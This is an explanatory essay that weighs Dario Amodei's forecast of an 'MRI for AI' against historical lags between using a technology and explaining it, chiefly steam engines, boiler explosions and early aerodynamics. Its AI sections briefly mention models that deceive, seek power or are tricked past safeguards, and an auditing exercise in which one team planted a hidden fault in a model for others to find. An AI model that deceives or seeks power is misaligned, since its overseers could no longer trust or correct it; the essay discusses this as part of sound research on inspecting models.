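# How long sciences have taken to explain the technologies they study, and what that implies for AI interpretability

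## The forecast and the historical question it raises

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies that build these models can measure what a model does, but they mostly cannot explain how it reaches an answer, and they have no reliable way to inspect it for hidden faults. Some people in the industry expect interpretability to solve both problems within a few years. People ran steam engines and flew aircraft before anyone had a full theory of either. If those cases are similar enough to compare with AI, the time those theories took is evidence of how long it may take to explain AI models.

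### Why AI models are opaque

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so everything a program does results from instructions that somebody chose. A food delivery app, for example, lets customers tip the driver because a person added that option. The example comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Developers of an AI model instead choose a general design and a body of data, and an automatic procedure called training then sets the numbers inside the model.

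The design is usually a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed the method, gives the standard description in *Deep Learning* (2018). Each unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With this function, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.1 outputs 0.7. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −2 and the unit would output 0.

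Training finds the weights. The developers feed in an example, compare the output with the one they wanted, and express the difference as a single error, L. The procedure then moves each weight w a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. LeCun likens this to coming down a mountain in fog by always following the steepest slope. A language model outputs a probability for each word that might come next. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that, at a later stage, people rate whole answers and the system adjusts its weights to favour the ones they preferred.

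Repeating the step many times produces a model that works, but no explanation of how it works. The image-recognition networks in LeCun's 2018 slides had between 10 million and 1 billion adjustable numbers. Amodei describes the inside of a current language model as matrices of billions of such numbers. They are unlabeled, and nobody chose their individual values, so no designer can explain what a particular number is for. Amodei repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are grown more than they are built. He compares the developer to a gardener who controls the water, the light and the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant.

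Interpretability tries to supply the missing explanation. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, looks for the parts inside a model and the steps by which they produce behaviour. In early work on image models, researchers found single units that responded to cars, and traced how such a unit drew on others that responded to wheels lower in the picture. Language models were harder to interpret because most single units responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic and other groups then used sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of units, called features, that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the search had found about 3 per cent of them at most.

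Researchers can test a feature by intervening on it. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. This is better evidence that the feature affects the model's output than a correlation would be. Researchers have also traced chains of features, called circuits. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one circuit leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

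Amodei concedes that knowing such parts and steps is still some way from finding out what is wrong with a model. He describes one attempt to close this gap, in which one team deliberately planted a fault in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively, though he does not say how they would have done without them. The goal is a diagnostic science for AI, meaning organised knowledge that lets people examine a device and tell both how it works inside and what is wrong with it.

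### What Amodei forecast in April 2025

The best-known forecast about this ambition is in the same essay, which Reece (2025) quoted on his blog on 24 April. The forecast consists of three statements that differ in kind and in date.

| Kind of statement | Content | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of the company | Interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" | By 2027 |
| A personal bet | Developers can depend on interpretability to find out what is wrong with a model, even a highly advanced one: a "true 'MRI for AI'" | Within 5 to 10 years, so by some point between 2030 and 2035 |
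| A warning about AI itself | Systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist | As soon as 2026 or 2027 |

The 2027 goal is a target, and Amodei attaches no probability to it. He comes closest to forecasting success when he says he would "bet strongly" on it, given the field's current trajectory. The phrase suggests well over even odds, but he gives no number. His warning is about the earliest plausible arrival of very powerful AI, not the most likely year.

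The goal and the bet also describe different achievements. Suppose a model has ten faults and a tool dependably finds seven of them. That tool would arguably meet the 2027 goal by finding most of the faults. It could still fall well short of the MRI, Amodei's long-run aspiration, which is a checkup with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model past its safeguards. The checkup would also map what the model is good and bad at. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as a doctor does with a patient. If the three missed faults were all forms of deception, the tool would have failed where Amodei most wants it to work, because developers cannot settle from outward behaviour whether a model is deceptive.

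So Anthropic could reach the goal on time with the bet still undecided, or miss the goal and Amodei could still win the bet in 2033. Neither is easy to score. Amodei doesn't list the "model problems" or say what detection rate would count as reliable. The deadline is also ambiguous. In December 2026, "by 2027" leaves either less than a month or about thirteen months, depending on whether it includes 2027 itself.

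The dates matter because of the third statement, in which Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. If very powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027 and the MRI between 2030 and 2035, people would rely on systems they could not properly inspect for three to nine years. Amodei hopes that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they might use part of it to let interpretability catch up. On his own dates, that would not be enough unless powerful AI came later than the earliest year he names or the MRI came in less than five years.

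The race has tightened since then. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and warned that unchecked progress could outrun people's ability to understand these systems. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described AI as overtaking human abilities in one domain after another. On the interpretability side, Lindsey (2026) announced in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had shifted much of its effort from fully understanding models to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

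These distinctions are easy to lose in retelling. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites the essay, but attributes to "AI companies" a projection that it could take 5 to 10 years to understand model internals reliably. This differs from Amodei's bet in three ways, so a forecaster who started from the memo would be testing a claim he did not make. The memo makes one man's bet look like the view of an industry. It replaces diagnosing problems with understanding internals, a different task that may be easier or harder. Its time frame also reads more like an expected duration, whereas "within 5 to 10 years" allows for an early success.

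### Two opposed claims about history

Amodei defends his optimism by pointing to recent results, chiefly the work on circuits and the tests with planted faults. He says little about how other technologies fared, beyond a sweeping claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which he gives as the reason the public is right to be alarmed. In a footnote he allows that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail, such as economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain. Most of his examples are not manufactured, so they don't refute his claim about technology, but he doesn't test it against earlier cases.

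LeCun had argued something close to the opposite more than seven years earlier. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and compared the field's practice to alchemy in his talk. He complained that people didn't know why the things they built worked. In one example, changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers during training could lead to a very different result, although in principle the order should make no difference. Another example was batch normalisation, a widely used technique that *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) says works amazingly well although "we don't understand" it.

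LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, answered the next day, according to Synced (2017). He called the comparison insulting and, more to the point, wrong. The historical argument in LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, is that engineering artefacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He gave five examples:

- the lens and the telescope came before the theory of optics
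- the steam engine came before thermodynamics, the science of heat and work
- the aeroplane came before the aerodynamics of flight
- radio and data communication came before information theory
- the computer came before computer science

LeCun's reason was that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take on a complicated one only when it has become practically important. He compared blaming machine learning for its missing theory to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the theory of heat engines. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, partly because nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

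Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed the field up. His complaint was about teaching and communication. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let newcomers see why a method works. Neither man denied that practice had run ahead of understanding, but they disagreed about how worrying that was.

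LeCun has kept to his view. According to Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019), he told an audience that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics. In October 2021 a column in Quanta Magazine, *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, took up his argument and described trial and error as a stage that many fields pass through. Its main example is again the steam engine, but it also discusses ships, which people built and sailed for thousands of years, improving the hulls by experience, before the equations describing fluid motion appeared in the nineteenth century.

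The ships show a weakness in LeCun's argument as a guide to the future. He establishes that theory follows practice, but not how long it takes. His claim is equally true whether the theory came ten years after the technology or three thousand. His list also includes only artefacts that science eventually explained. Alchemy itself, as the Quanta column notes, promised too much and delivered too little. A fair sample would include practices that are still unexplained.

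Amodei and LeCun could both be right. Theories may usually come well after the technologies they explain, and people may still understand AI less than they understood any earlier technology. The builder of a steam engine knew what each part was for, because he had put it there, but he did not know the physics of heat. The developer of an AI model knows all the arithmetic but does not know what most of the parts are for. Amodei and LeCun disagree about whether that difference is large enough to set AI apart. If AI's opacity has no precedent, history gives Amodei little support for expecting it to be resolved within ten years. If it is ordinary, LeCun can expect an explanation eventually, but the usual wait may be far longer than the time available.

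### Forecasting from past cases

Forecasters' standard approach to a question like this is to start from how similar past cases turned out. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The owner can find nothing wrong with the week-by-week plan, but she asks ten neighbours with similar houses how long their kitchens took. One got a kitchen within six weeks, seven waited longer, and two are still waiting after four months. The ten kitchens are her reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help forecast it. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across the class. Here, one in ten kitchens was finished within six weeks. She can start from that rate and adjust it if her builder has a larger crew than the others had. The rate also depends on which neighbours she asks. If she had asked only those with finished kitchens, it would have risen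 to one in eight, simply because she had left out the worst cases.

Amodei argues from recent progress in interpretability itself. His argument may be sound, and he knows the work at first hand, but it doesn't consider how long similar efforts have taken. The relevant comparisons would be other technologies that people used widely before they understood them. For each one, the lag is the number of years from deployment to a stated milestone in understanding the device, where deployment means the first year of routine use outside the inventor's workshop or laboratory. The forecast therefore raises the questions of how long comparable sciences took and whether AI is comparable.

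Steam power and aircraft are obvious cases to compare with AI, since LeCun relies on both. Metal structures belong with them because engineers had to learn to find cracks they could not see, which is closer to Amodei's MRI than any general theory is. Software is the technology most like AI, except that people write it. Drugs give the most reason to doubt the word "unprecedented", because doctors prescribed some of them for decades without knowing how they worked, and nobody designed the human body they act on.

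## Dating a lag, with the steam engine as the example

The length of a lag depends on which events mark its start and end. The first commercial steam engine, in 1712, came nearly 140 years before the mature theory of heat, in about 1850. James Watt's improved design of 1765 came 59 years before the first outline of that theory, in 1824. If air pressure counts as the explanation of the engine, the lag is negative, because physicists understood air pressure before anyone had built a practical engine. All of these dates are correct, so a forecaster who compares technologies has to choose in advance which kinds of events to use, and then use the same kinds for every technology.

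### What starts and stops the clock

Deployment starts the clock. Only routine use qualifies, so neither a patent nor a demonstration model counts. Four milestones can stop the clock:

- first explanation: the earliest published account of the mechanism that scientists later accepted
- predictive theory: a theory from which designers can calculate how a device will behave before they build it
- reliable inspection: a procedure for finding hidden faults whose success rate somebody has measured
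- required practice: the point at which a law or standard obliges people to use the theory or the inspection

With a first explanation, the owner of a factory boiler can understand why boilers burst. With a predictive theory, the boilermaker can calculate what pressure a new boiler will withstand. With reliable inspection, an engineer can find the thin plate in an old boiler and state what percentage of thin plates he would miss. Once a law requires the inspection, the owner cannot refuse it. The milestones need not come in this order, and lawmakers have required inspections before anyone knew how well they worked.

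Sources disagree even about famous dates. In a 1992 paper comparing steam engines with software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson dates Thomas Newcomen's engine to around 1700. Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, dates it to around 1710. Both are round figures, and the usual date is 1712, when a Newcomen engine began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley in the English Midlands.

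The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* dates Watt's steam engine to the 1760s, Gomory's *Technology Development* (1983) to about 1775, and Leveson to 1786. The first two dates are both right, but they fit different events. Watt thought of his separate condenser in 1765, and the first engines with one entered commercial use in 1776. Leveson's date is a mistake, since by 1786 Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had been selling engines for ten years.

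Four rules deal with most such conflicts:

- Name the event exactly before looking up its date: "the first engine at work in a mine" rather than "Newcomen".
- Prefer a document from the time, or a historian who worked from such documents, to a passing mention.
- If good sources still disagree, take the dates that give the shorter lag.
- Decide beforehand what question the explanation has to answer.

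Taking the shorter lag favours people who expect interpretability to catch up quickly, so if the lags still come out long, the choice of dates is not the reason. For the steam engine, this means starting with Newcomen's, which Gomory notes was the first reliable and widely used engine. One could argue that deployment began with Thomas Savery, who was selling a steam pump by about 1698, but Gomory notes that his design fell into disuse. Starting with Savery would add 14 years to every lag.

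### The engine from Newcomen to thermodynamics

Newcomen's engine got its force from the atmosphere. Steam from a boiler filled a cylinder below a piston, and a spray of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a near-vacuum. The air outside pushed the piston down, which pulled down one end of a heavy beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. Fresh steam let the piston rise again, and the cycle repeated up to 15 times a minute.

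Cohen estimates that the engine turned only about 0.5 per cent of its fuel's heat into work. Engineers compared engines by their duty, the work done per bushel of coal, measured in millions of foot-pounds (one foot-pound lifts a pound by one foot). Gomory gives the Newcomen engine a duty of about 4, while the same money spent on horses bought 14 to 24 million foot-pounds. The engine stayed in use because coal mines flooded without it.

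Around 1767 John Smeaton raised the duty to between 7 and 12, largely by boring cylinders more accurately. Watt, who was repairing a model of a Newcomen engine, realised that every stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it. His separate condenser let the cylinder stay hot. That and a later design, in which steam also pushed the piston, raised the duty to between 24 and 35. By 1830 engines with several cylinders and high-pressure steam had reached nearly 100. Engineers had made the engine about 25 times as efficient while scientists still misunderstood heat.

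The engine's appearance partly explains the delay. According to the University of Houston, an observer saw a piston, a rocking arm and flowing steam, and thought of a waterwheel. The burning coal was out of sight, so people tried to explain the engine through pressure and flow and paid little attention to temperature.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the idea on which the accepted explanation rests. An engine can do work only when heat passes from something hot to something cold. The most work it can do depends on those two temperatures, whatever its design. In modern form, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is:

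1 − Tc/Th

Here Th is the temperature of the steam and Tc that of the condenser, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). For steam at 373 K, the ordinary boiling point of water, and a condenser at 313 K, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16 per cent. At most 16 of every 100 units of heat can become work, and the condenser has to take away the rest.

An engine more efficient than an ideal reversible one would make fuel unnecessary. Suppose the ideal engine, run backwards, uses 16 units of work to take 84 units of heat from the condenser and return 100 to the boiler. Suppose also that an inventor's engine gets 20 units of work from 100 units of heat and passes 80 to the condenser. If he uses 16 of those 20 units to drive the ideal engine backwards, the boiler gets back the 100 units of heat it lost, while the condenser gains 80 and loses 84. The inventor is left with 4 units of work, obtained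 just by cooling the condenser. He could repeat this forever without burning any coal, which contradicts all experience.

Carnot wrongly thought that heat flowed through an engine undiminished, as water flows through a waterwheel, so that all 100 units would reach the condenser. Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, in 1851 replaced this with the modern view that some of the heat turns into work, but they kept Carnot's principle that the limit depends on the temperatures. Under the rule about shorter lags, the explanation dates from 1824, because scientists kept Carnot's central idea, though a strict judge might say that nobody explained the engine before 1850.

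The corrected theory of about 1850 counts as predictive because a designer can use it to compare changes on paper. Cooling the condenser to 293 K raises the efficiency limit from 16 to 21 per cent. Heating the steam to 423 K instead, which takes nearly five times atmospheric pressure, raises it to 26 per cent. If a duty of 4 meant 0.5 per cent, the best engines of 1830 had already reached roughly 12 per cent. Their builders had reached that efficiency mostly by trial and error.

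### The objection that science came first

LeCun lists the steam engine among the devices that came before their theory. Cohen, a historian of science, argues that it depended on science from the start. Galileo had learned from craftsmen that a suction pump cannot raise water more than about 10 metres. His followers, among them Evangelista Torricelli, experimented with columns of mercury and concluded that the weight of the outside air held the mercury up, with empty space above it. Blaise Pascal confirmed this, and Otto von Guericke showed how strongly the air presses.

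Christiaan Huygens then designed an engine that would use gunpowder to empty a cylinder of air. His assistant Denis Papin replaced the gunpowder with steam, which left a vacuum when it condensed, and had a small working model by about 1690. Newcomen's engine created a vacuum the same way. Cohen thinks this idea was so contrary to common sense that craftsmen could not have arrived at it through skill alone.

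Science helped Watt too. He worked at the University of Glasgow, where Joseph Black had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam and releases when the steam condenses. A kilogram of condensing steam can bring more than five kilograms of ice-cold water to the boil. In a paper in the IEEE PSES newsletter, Leveson describes Watt as unique among the early engine inventors in his contact with scientists who studied heat.

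Cohen is right about the force that pushes the piston down, which Papin had explained 22 years before the engine was deployed. But a mine owner could not learn from Papin why his engine burned so much coal, or how much less a better one might burn. Black's discovery explains where much of the heat goes, but sets no limit on the work that heat can do. Cohen himself finds that the new mathematical science did not change the methods of seventeenth-century craftsmen, and he credits mostly British artisans with closing the gap by trial and error.

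For a comparison with AI, the better question is how an engine turns some of its heat into work and where it loses the rest, because a diagnostic science has to find out what is wrong with a device. Developers of AI models already know the arithmetic each unit performs, much as Newcomen's contemporaries could know about air pressure. The lag to a first explanation of how engines turn heat into work is 112 years.

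### Why high-pressure boilers burst

Carnot's limit also explains why high-pressure steam is useful. Water under pressure boils at a higher temperature, and hotter steam can do more work. Watt opposed high-pressure steam because he expected boilers to explode, and his own engines used only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States introduced high-pressure engines.

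One such engine was working in Greenwich in September 1803, when its boiler exploded. In a history quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), Richard Hills writes that the boy who had learned to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Pressures kept rising. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, reports 50 to 125 pounds on the early steamboats of the American West and more than 200 by the mid-1850s.

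Nobody knows exactly how many people the explosions killed. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. A recount by David Denault, cited by Bernhardt, found 2,221 deaths in roughly the same period, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes an older estimate of 3,270. For boilers of all kinds, the fullest contemporary list is *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* by Edward Marten, chief engineer of a British boiler insurance company. He counted 1,046 explosions and 4,076 deaths from the start of the century to 1866, but could not classify the cause of 397 of the explosions.

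In 1824 the US House of Representatives considered barring high-pressure engines from steamboats, but the resolution died. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention and Technology, says there was "virtually no information available" about engines and boilers at the time. One popular theory of boiler explosions was that steam broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Another was that cold water flashed into steam when it entered an overheated boiler.

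The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, tested these ideas between 1831 and 1836 with federal money. Its team even blew up boilers in a quarry. Langlois and colleagues summarise the results:

- Water did not decompose into an explosive gas inside the boiler.
- Injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, and more water lowered it further.
- A boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

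The best date for a first explanation is 1836, when the Franklin Institute published its first report of experiments. Few boatmen read it. Only 500 copies were printed separately, and the findings didn't reach a wide public until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report that had a print run of 10,000. In 1866 a jury in Leicester still blamed an explosion on decomposed steam.

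By then Marten could give an account close to the modern one. Most explosions came from some ordinary defect, very often wear or corrosion that had weakened the boiler until it failed at its normal working pressure. The first tear releases the pressure on water far above its usual boiling point. Part of the water turns to steam at once and drives the pieces of the boiler apart. At 60 pounds per square inch, each cubic foot of water has the explosive effect of a pound of gunpowder.

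A boilermaker could calculate the strength of a new boiler with simple arithmetic. The stress in the wall of a cylinder is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. The western steamboat boilers that Langlois and colleagues describe were 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron could bear roughly five times as much.

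Engineers had a predictive theory for sound boilers but not for the worn ones that were bursting, because makers could not predict where a plate would thin or how fast. Marten describes a plate in Sheffield that corrosion had thinned to an eighth of an inch in about 18 months, and one in Dudley that had gone from half an inch to a sixteenth. If the wall of the steamboat boiler wore down to a sixteenth of an inch, the stress would be about 37,000 pounds per square inch, more than many riveted seams could hold. *Learning from ignorance* (Safety in Engineering, 2022) describes progress from the later nineteenth century as largely empirical for many decades, with designers and operators learning from accidents.

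### Laws, inspections and falling accident rates

Steamboats became safer anyway. In figures from Langlois and colleagues, the five-year average on the western rivers fell from 44 explosions per billion person-miles, counting passengers and crew, in 1825–29 to 20 in 1832–36 and 9 in 1847–51. More than half of this fall came before the Franklin Institute's findings could have had much effect.

Much of the improvement came from craftsmen making small changes. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft. When the boat stopped, the pumps stopped too, but the fire kept boiling the water away. Boatmen knew that explosions tended to happen when the water was low, but not why. The "doctor" pump came into wide use in the years before 1852. It kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked, which removed a common cause of explosions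 whether or not boatmen understood it.

The first federal steamboat law, passed in 1838, required two inspections a year but did not specify what inspectors should check. Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect. The U.S. Congress passed a stricter act on 30 August 1852, which denied papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure inside to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. They could also license engineers and order changes.

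The average rate then fell to about 2 explosions per billion person-miles in 1856–60. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without the law the rate in 1853 would have been 9.5, compared with an actual 2.2. The law's effect is less certain than this comparison makes it seem. Bernhardt reports that Denault, one of Langlois's two co-authors, had concluded in his thesis a year before their paper that nobody could show that the inspection service had reduced deaths and injuries.

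The 1852 law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers. A count that Scientific American printed in March 1881 listed 47 explosions in sawmills and other woodworking plants, and 15 on steamboats, on other vessels or in docks. The explosions in the full count killed 259 people. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States, and one explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58. Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908. In about 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a uniform boiler code, which states and cities then wrote into law.

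Britain was slower to legislate but had fewer deaths. The Irish Statute Book's *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* provided for inquiries after an explosion, but in 1895 the government still had no general duty to inspect boilers. Leveson credits enforced standards with a dramatic fall in British explosions and cites only 14 deaths in 1905, compared with the roughly 79 a year that Marten's figures imply for 1866 to 1870. But in 1895 the minister responsible estimated that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. If he was right, either explosions had become less deadly or most of the improvement came after 1895.

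Nobody had measured how well any of these inspections worked, and experts contradicted one another:

- Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without the water-pressure test.
- Marten thought that test inadequate by itself, because old boilers had withstood double their working pressure while dangerously corroded. He preferred frequent examination of every part, inside and out.
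- Marten believed that periodic examination would have caught nearly all the faults behind the 219 British explosions of 1866–70. His company sold inspections.
- A parliamentary committee decided in 1871 that inspection could not have prevented a great number of explosions.

The engineering manual *Steam* reports that inspectors for an American boiler insurer had found 24,944 fractures in boiler plates, 11,259 of them already dangerous. Even a count that large could not give a detection rate, because nobody knew how many fractures the inspectors had missed.

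### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson (1994), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, used this history to warn programmers. According to the fuller 1992 version in the IEEE PSES newsletter, engineers quickly learned about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing, partly because the designers did not fully understand what went on inside a boiler and partly because operators had reasons to override the devices.

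Bernhardt describes a similar device, the Evans safety guard, which used an easily melted alloy to warn of overheating. By 1855 the US Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats. It apparently worked badly, the boats' engineers hated it, and inspectors had dropped it by the early 1860s. The guard had grown out of the Franklin Institute's research, so a better understanding of explosions did not by itself produce a good safety device.

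The dates support only part of Leveson's claim. Engineers were slow to learn about thermodynamics, since Carnot published more than a century after Newcomen's engine. The Franklin Institute explained boiler explosions only 12 years after Carnot, and within about 35 years of the arrival of high-pressure steam. The understanding of boilers fell behind later. Designers could calculate the limit on an engine's efficiency by about 1850, but in 1915 they still could not calculate when a worn boiler would burst.

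Leveson thought that software in the early 1990s was at the same stage as steam engines when their boilers were exploding. Computers were improving faster than methods for writing dependable programs, and programmers were using safety techniques whose assumptions nobody had properly tested. One such technique was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the result that most versions agree on.

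Suppose a system takes a majority vote among three programs, each of which fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a million. If all three contain the same mistake, they fail together on one input in 1,000, and the vote achieves nothing. Leveson cites a series of experiments that cast doubt on independence. She advised keeping dangerous systems simple until the science improved. She preferred a Canadian reactor shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code to a British one with 100,000, which was too large for the best checking methods of the time.

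The comparison is imperfect because boilers weaken with use, whereas a program's mistakes are usually there from the start. It still helps in judging Amodei's forecast, because it separates explaining a device from finding its faults. An AI "MRI" is a form of inspection, so boiler inspection is a closer precedent for it than the explanation of the steam engine.

### Dates for the engine and the boiler

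Where engineers had not reached a milestone by 1915, the table gives a minimum lag.

| Milestone | Steam engine, deployed 1712 | Lag | High-pressure boiler, deployed about 1800 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 1824 (Carnot) | 112 years | 1836 (Franklin Institute) | About 35 years |
| Predictive theory | About 1850 (Clausius and Kelvin) | About 140 years | Not by 1915 for worn boilers | More than 115 years |
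| Reliable inspection | Not scored: the dangerous faults were in the boiler | – | Not by 1915 | More than 115 years |
| Required practice | Not scored | – | 1852 for US passenger steamboats; about 1915 for US boilers generally (ASME code) | About 50 years; about 115 years |

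## Aerodynamics after the first aircraft

The aeroplane fits LeCun's rule less well than the steam engine does. The German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta worked out the essential point about how a wing produces lift in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers flew. But the Wrights did not use his work, and most British experts did not accept the theory until about 1926. Engineers took longer still to learn why some aircraft shook apart, or how much stability pilots needed. Aircraft therefore have several lags between invention and explanation, ranging from less than zero to more than 30 years.

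The lags for most of these problems are measured from 1909. The flights of 1903 were experiments, and Europeans first saw the Wrights' improved machine in 1908. In 1909 the US Army bought a Wright aeroplane and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. European armed forces then began to invest heavily in aviation, according to *Why airplanes fly* (Schatzberg, 2013). Measuring from 1903 instead would add six years to each of these lags.

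### What the Wrights knew in 1903

In 1901 the Wrights' second glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated, NASA reports. They had used the standard formula, which multiplied four numbers: the wing's area, the square of its speed, a figure for its angle taken from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, and a constant, Smeaton's coefficient. It was named after John Smeaton, the engineer who devised it and who had also improved Newcomen's engine.

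The Wright brothers suspected that Lilienthal's lift table was wrong. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes how they tested it. They mounted a bicycle wheel on its side at the front of a bicycle and fixed a flat plate and a small curved wing to its rim. According to the table, the wing's lift should have balanced the push of the air on the plate. The wheel turned when they rode through Dayton, so at least one of the figures they had inherited was wrong. They then built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end and a balance inside, and measured 38 model wings in it.

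By mid-December 1901 the Wrights had found, to their surprise, that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. The main error was in Smeaton's coefficient, which engineers had trusted for almost 150 years. NASA gives the old value as 0.005 and the Wrights' as about 0.0033. Using the lower value cuts the predicted lift by a third, which accounts for about half of the shortfall. Much of the rest probably came from applying Lilienthal's figures to wings of different proportions.

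In 1903 the Wrights knew how much lift many shapes would give, but had no theory to explain why. *Your Science T-Shirt Doesn't Fly* (Petroski and Denning, 2016) reports that they had asked the Smithsonian Institution for research papers and received little of value. The established theories of fluid motion would not have helped, because, as Schatzberg notes, they predicted either no lift or far less than real wings produced.

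### How a wing lifts

Suppose a wing measures 2 metres from front to back and moves at 40 metres per second. Seen from the wing, air passes over the top at 45 metres per second and underneath at 35. Subtracting the general flow of 40 leaves 5 metres per second backwards above the wing and 5 forwards below it, which amounts to a current going round the wing. The strength of this current is called the circulation. You calculate it by going once round the wing, multiplying the air's speed along each stretch by the length of that stretch, and adding the results, with air moving against you counted as negative. Here the circulation is 45 × 2 − 35 × 2, or 20 square metres per second.

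Kutta in 1902 and the Russian Nikolai Joukowski in 1906 independently proved how lift depends on circulation, as Prandtl, in *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics*, recounts:

L′ = ρ · V · Γ

L′ is the lift on each metre of the wing's span, ρ the density of the air, V the flight speed and Γ the circulation. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the example gives 1.2 × 40 × 20, or 960 newtons, enough to hold up about 98 kilograms. Faster air has lower pressure, so the pressure below the wing exceeds the pressure above it by ½ × 1.2 × (45² − 35²), or 480 newtons per square metre. Over the wing's 2 metres from front to back, that also gives 960 newtons for each metre of span.

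To predict lift, a designer also needs to know how much circulation a wing will have. Kutta determined this by requiring the air to leave the sharp rear edge smoothly, which only one value of Γ allows for each shape and angle. Engineers express lift as a coefficient, C_L, which is the lift divided by ½ρV² and by the wing's area. For a thin flat plate, C_L = 2π sin α, where α is the angle between the plate and the oncoming air. The wing in the example has a C_L of 0.5, which a flat plate would match at an angle of about 4.6 degrees.

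Lord Kelvin had proved that the circulation round any loop of frictionless fluid never changes, which seemed to mean that air at rest could never start to circulate round a wing. Ludwig Prandtl, who led the German research at Göttingen, explained how it does. When the wing first moves, air rushes round the rear edge and rolls up into a vortex, which the wing leaves behind. An equal and opposite circulation remains round the wing, so the total is still zero. The wing sheds more vortices until the air flows smoothly off its rear edge, which happens within a short distance of travel.

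Prandtl had already worked out why a frictionless theory could describe real air. In August 1904, he gave a talk in Heidelberg on what became known as the boundary layer. His idea, as summarised in Physics Today (2005), was that air touching a surface sticks to it, while air a very short distance away moves at nearly full speed, so friction matters only in the thin layer between. Engineers can therefore use the frictionless equations outside the layer and a simpler form of the full equations of fluid motion inside it, which they can solve step by step from the front of a body to the back.

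The layer also explains stalling. Pressure rises towards the rear of a wing, and air that has lost energy to friction cannot keep moving against it. That air stops, and the flow breaks away from the surface. If a pilot tilts a wing too steeply, the flow breaks away over much of the upper surface and the lift drops sharply.

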